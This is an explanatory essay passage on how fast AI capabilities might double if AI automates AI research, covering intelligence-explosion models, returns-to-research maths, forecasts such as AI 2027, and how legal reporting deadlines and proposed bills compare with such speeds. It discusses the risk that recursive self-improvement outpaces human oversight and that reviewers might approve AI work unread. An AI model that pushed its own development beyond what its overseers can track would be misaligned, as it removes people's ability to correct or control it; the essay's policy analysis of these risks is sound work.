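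Others expect AI's effects on society to grow more slowly than its capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that it will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. Two of them made this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

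One of their examples is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. If discovery takes two years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times faster shortens the process from ten years to 8.2. Another tenfold improvement shortens it only to 8.02. A delay factor for capability is then almost no help in predicting when patients benefit. Kapoor and colleagues ask how trials themselves could become faster, rather than treating such bottlenecks as fixed.

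They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This agrees with METR's results on judgment and with Naam's figures.

The argument is stronger for benefits, and for harms that follow from wide adoption, than for deliberate misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new model, whereas a criminal group can download one and start using it the same day. The rise in attacks during the autumn of 2026 suggests that attackers face fewer bottlenecks than most organisations. However, the British agency's view that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of these attacks supports Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience.

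Kapoor and colleagues would concentrate on making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents, whereas many of the AI industry's critics want above all to slow the growth in capabilities. The researchers accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Slow institutions are also a reason to begin building this resilience early. If a public body needs three years to reform itself and capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will finish ten doublings later, when models can complete tasks about a thousand times as long as when it started.

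## AI capability doubling in weeks

METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months covers a period in which people have directed most of the research behind each new model. If AI systems took over that work, each improvement could speed up the next, and the doubling time might fall to weeks. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research nonprofit Forethought, explains how this could happen. Companies already use AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Future systems may handle the entire research cycle, from forming a question to testing and refining a new model.

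Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the resulting surge in capabilities an intelligence explosion, and distinguish three feedback loops that could drive it, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. Chips take months to manufacture, so a doubling time of a few weeks would have to come mainly from better software on existing chips.

### Why returns to research decide the speed

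Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per day. But the easy improvements come first, and later ones take more work. Let λ (the returns to research) be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/λ) times as much effort as the one before. Twice as much effort is available per day, so each doubling takes a fraction f of the time of the last, where

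f = 2^(1/λ − 1).

If λ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research. A λ of 1.2 gives an f of 0.89, and a λ of 2 gives 0.71.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from the record of algorithmic progress that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, so λ could be above 1. That record is hard to interpret because researchers had more chips to experiment with almost every year. If the extra chips caused part of the progress, the returns to research effort alone are lower than they appear.

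In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast and how far software could improve. They guessed that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a central value of 8. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for λ, with a central value of 1.2. They put the limit of software efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. To estimate the limit, Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, and he describes their answers as especially speculative.

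Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At one doubling every 3.6 months, three years of progress is ten doublings, so fitting it into a year requires a doubling every five weeks on average. Fitting in ten years requires one every 11 days. Both doubling times are somewhat too short, because Davidson and Houlden measured progress against the slower pace of earlier years.

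The shortest doubling time also depends on how returns fall as software approaches its limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that software efficiency was doubling about every eight months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut that to one month. Suppose λ then falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the limit. If λ starts at its central value of 1.2, the shortest doubling time is 29 days with the nearest limit in the range and 21 days with the furthest, so nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over. If λ starts at 2, the shortest doubling time is about a week with the nearest limit and five hours with the furthest.

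### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known description of such an acceleration is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. One version of its forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Doubling times could shrink this way even if research did not speed up. AI 2027 argued that later doublings may be easier because an AI that can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. In that case, the shrinking doubling time would partly reflect how time horizons measure ability, and harm might not accelerate with it.

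In the scenario, AI also speeds up research itself. The scenario estimates that algorithms would improve 5 times as fast as with human researchers alone once AI can do all the coding, 25 times as fast once it surpasses the best human researchers in general, and 250 times as fast once it is far beyond them. It attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power, which would not speed up, so a fivefold multiplier makes total progress three times as fast. Applied to the present trend, the three multipliers give doubling times of about five weeks, eight days and 21 hours. These times are too short to the extent that AI was already speeding up research when METR measured the trend.

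The multipliers allow for limited computing power, but they rest largely on the authors' judgment. The same group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, represents the research process in more detail. It calculates the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and derives the time horizon from it. Progress depends on coding work, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

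Once AI does all the coding, experiments still take computing power, so further acceleration has to come mostly from better research taste. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling is shorter than the last until software nears its limits. Otherwise, automated coding gives progress a boost that later fades. Users can change the model's parameters, so it has no single shortest doubling time.

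When the group released the model, its forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the earlier model's, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher has since published a simplified version of the model that estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research.

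### Doubling every month, two weeks or week

The table applies the delay factor to these faster rates, assuming that harm grows in proportion to capability.

| Doubling time | Damage after a week's delay, as a multiple | Damage after a month's delay, as a multiple | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.05 | 1.2 | 12 months |
| 1 month | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.3 months |
| 2 weeks | 1.41 | 4.5 | 47 days |
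| 1 week | 2.0 | 20 | 23 days |

If AI capability doubled every two weeks, it would grow slightly faster than Liberia's reported Ebola cases did in the summer of 2014. If it doubled every week, it would still grow only about half as fast as COVID-19 did in March 2020. Human institutions can affect the outcome at these speeds, unlike with the Slammer worm, but they would have days or weeks to act instead of months or years.

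Outsiders would also know less about the current state of AI. If capability doubled every week and a developer tested each model for two weeks before release, its newest internal model would be about four times as capable as the one it was releasing. The public, and any regulator that examined only released models, would always be that far behind.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

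If the first doubling takes time T and each one takes a fraction f of the time of the last, then all the doublings together take

T + fT + f²T + … = T / (1 − f).

With a T of 3.6 months and an f of 0.8 (a λ of about 1.5), an endless series of doublings would take 18 months. This total is very sensitive to f. It rises to three years if f is 0.9 and six years if f is 0.95.

The starting level does not appear in the formula. In 2025, a critic of AI 2027 who writes as titotal objected that the accelerating version of its forecast therefore gives nearly the same date for very different estimates of what AI can do today. The date depends mostly on the assumed value of f, which nobody has measured.

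In such a series, the next doubling always takes the same share of the time left, which is a fifth when f is 0.8. The delay factor therefore depends on when the delay falls. If M is the time left when action could have taken effect, a delay of d multiplies capability by

(M / (M − d))^3.1

when f is 0.8. The exponent is 0.693 divided by the negative of the natural logarithm of f.

| Time left in the series | Length of the next doubling | Multiple after a week's delay | Multiple after a month's delay |
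|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.6 months | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 18 days | 1.28 | 3.5 |
| 1 month | 6 days | 2.3 | no limit |

Unlike under steady growth, a week of delay has a much smaller effect early than late. A week lost at the beginning adds 4% to the level, while a week lost in the last month more than doubles it. If a government estimated the effect of delay from the current doubling time, its estimate would be nearly right at first but far too low a year later.

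The acceleration would also be hard to detect in time. If f is 0.9, the next four doublings take 12.4 months instead of 14.4, and after a year the time horizon is about 50% longer than it would be under steady growth. The uncertainty in a single METR measurement can be much larger than that difference. Results from several models would reduce the uncertainty, but one of the three years would pass before the two curves were clearly different.

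Physical limits must end the doublings, because nothing can double infinitely often in a finite time. Even the best software needs some computation to do a task, chips perform a limited number of operations a second, and researchers have to test an improvement before they can build on it. If f stayed at 0.8, the 20th doubling would take about a day and a half, and the 53rd would take less than a minute and a half, which is too short for any useful training run.

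But a limit that far away would hardly change when most of the growth happens. Twenty doublings would take 17.8 of the 18 months. The time horizon would stop being a useful measure before then. Starting from 27 hours, it would take fewer than 12 doublings to reach tasks of 80,000 hours, about the length of a person's career. In the accelerating series, models would reach that point after about 16.5 months.

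### Signs of acceleration

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. Decrypt, a news site, reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

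The following month, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

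Both accounts can be right. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants of the same generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the releases don't mean that capability doubled several times.

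Google's steady index is good evidence that a runaway loop had not begun by October, but weak evidence about whether one could begin. While people still steer most of the work, research effort grows only as fast as the company adds staff, chips and AI assistance, so progress can be steady whether λ is above or below 1. The difference would become clear only after AI had taken over most of the research, because each improvement would then add directly to the research effort.

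METR's trials with software developers suggest that AI's contribution is growing. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR reports that newer models speed developers up considerably, but that it can no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw results probably understate the gain. Many developers also run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task a poorer measure of how much they get done.

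When programmers work faster, AI research speeds up by less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Models still do poorly at deciding what to try next, as METR's tests of their judgment showed.

### Computing power, experiments and data

Steps that AI cannot speed up would limit AI research, as clinical trials limit drug development. If such steps took up half of today's research time, completing everything else instantly would only double the pace, and capability would double every 1.8 months. For capability to double every month, these steps must take up less than 28% of today's research time. The share must be below 13% for a doubling every two weeks and below 6.4% for a doubling every week.

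Eth and Davidson examine two steps that hold back AI research. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They argue that researchers could work around both. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same improvements that make models more capable could also shorten both steps. If software became eight times as efficient, a three-month training run would take 11 days.

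A developer can use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. For capability to keep doubling faster, part of each efficiency gain must go into shortening training runs. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, which takes less time than starting again, though nobody knows how many capability doublings they could achieve that way.

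It is unclear whether many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power could largely replace each other, which would allow a software-driven explosion in AI capability. Another version accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models. It found that adding researchers or computing power was of little use without more of the other, which implies that a shortage of chips would soon hold back such an explosion.

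A lack of data could also slow progress. AI can generate its own practice material where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. That is harder in open-ended work, where people have to judge the results or try a product in use. Much AI research can be checked automatically, because a test score shows whether a change helped. But researchers choose among many possible changes, and the benefits of a change may not appear until someone trains a much larger model.

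These arguments make a steady weekly doubling less likely than a monthly one, because weekly doubling would require nearly every step of research to run about 16 times as fast. They don't rule out a large one-time acceleration. Even if 20% of the work could not be sped up, capability could still double every 22 days.

### Deadlines in law

In a safety report on its earlier Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind lists the risk that AI could progress so fast that human oversight and governance struggle to respond in time. Current laws and bills give some idea of how long a response takes.

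California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

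The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

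A draft US bill proposed by Anthropic would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The next table shows how much capability would grow within these deadlines.

| Time allowed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every month | Every two weeks | Every week |
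|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 72 hours | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 15 days | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 8 | 92 | 8,400 |

At the present pace, AI capabilities hardly change during California's 15-day reporting period. If they doubled every two weeks, a developer's capabilities would have doubled by the time the state received a report filed on the last day. The deadlines of one to three days would remain workable even if capabilities doubled every week, but each starts only when somebody has discovered an incident or finished an assessment. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would examine each lab periodically. If they did so every three months, a new danger would arise six weeks on average before the next evaluation began, so the 72-hour deadline would account for only a small part of the delay.

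After developers report an incident, officials still have to decide what to do and make sure that developers comply. Passing a new law takes even longer. The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and one Republican in the House are preparing, would require safety plans and incident reports from leading developers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three bills before Congress, but see the timetable as its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

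In 18 months, capability would double five times at the present pace, 18 times at one doubling a month and 78 times at one a week. Seventy-eight doublings is well above even Davidson and Houlden's highest estimate of how far software can improve, so growth that fast would have ended before the rules applied. If doubling times shrank from 3.6 months with an f of 0.8, the whole series of doublings would fit into the same 18 months. With an f of 0.9, capability would grow about 95-fold in that time, compared with 32-fold under steady growth, and would be doubling every seven or eight weeks by the time the rules began.

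Under the draft's emergency exception, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost as soon as the bill became law if a model posed a serious and immediate danger. The executive branch can also move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a deadline about four weeks after their article appeared.

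### Shortening the delay or slowing the growth

If capability doubled every week, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to one would limit growth during the reporting period to about 10%. Slowing growth to the present pace would do the same without changing the deadline.

The difference between responding faster and slowing growth is larger when a response has several stages. Suppose that reporting an incident takes 15 days, deciding what to do takes 30, and carrying out the decision takes another 30. If capability doubles every week, it grows about 1,700-fold over those 75 days. Cutting the reporting stage to one day still leaves 420-fold growth. Slowing growth to one doubling a month leaves only 5.5-fold growth over the full 75 days, because capability grows less during every stage. Automatic triggers, like those needed against computer worms, could shorten the decision stage.

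The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, another bill in Congress, would help people notice sooner that AI research is accelerating. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is done without human review. MeriTalk reports that participation in federal evaluations would remain voluntary. These figures could reveal an acceleration earlier than time horizons would, because they measure the automation that causes it.

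The SAFE AI Act would also let the government slow growth directly. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to address the pace of development and self-improvement. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or within limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

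A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce if capability were doubling every week. METR's evaluations usually take a week or two, so a model could exceed the limit by one or two doublings before anyone had measured it. Regulators can check computing power more easily, but software improvements could cause explosive growth without any additional chips. A limit on computing power would slow research most if experiments are a bottleneck, but in that case an extreme acceleration is less likely anyway. If AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips, the danger is greater and the limit does less to reduce it.

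A requirement for human oversight does not have this weakness. If people had to do steps that take up 10% of today's research time, and could not do them any faster, research could become at most ten times as fast, and capability would double at most once every 11 days. But reviewers under pressure might approve AI's work without reading it, and then the requirement would no longer slow research down.

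Slowing growth also delays the benefits of more capable AI, including better defences. An American law would not bind developers elsewhere, so if they kept accelerating, the limit would lengthen the doubling time only for the companies it covered. Whitesides' office also proposes that the government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.
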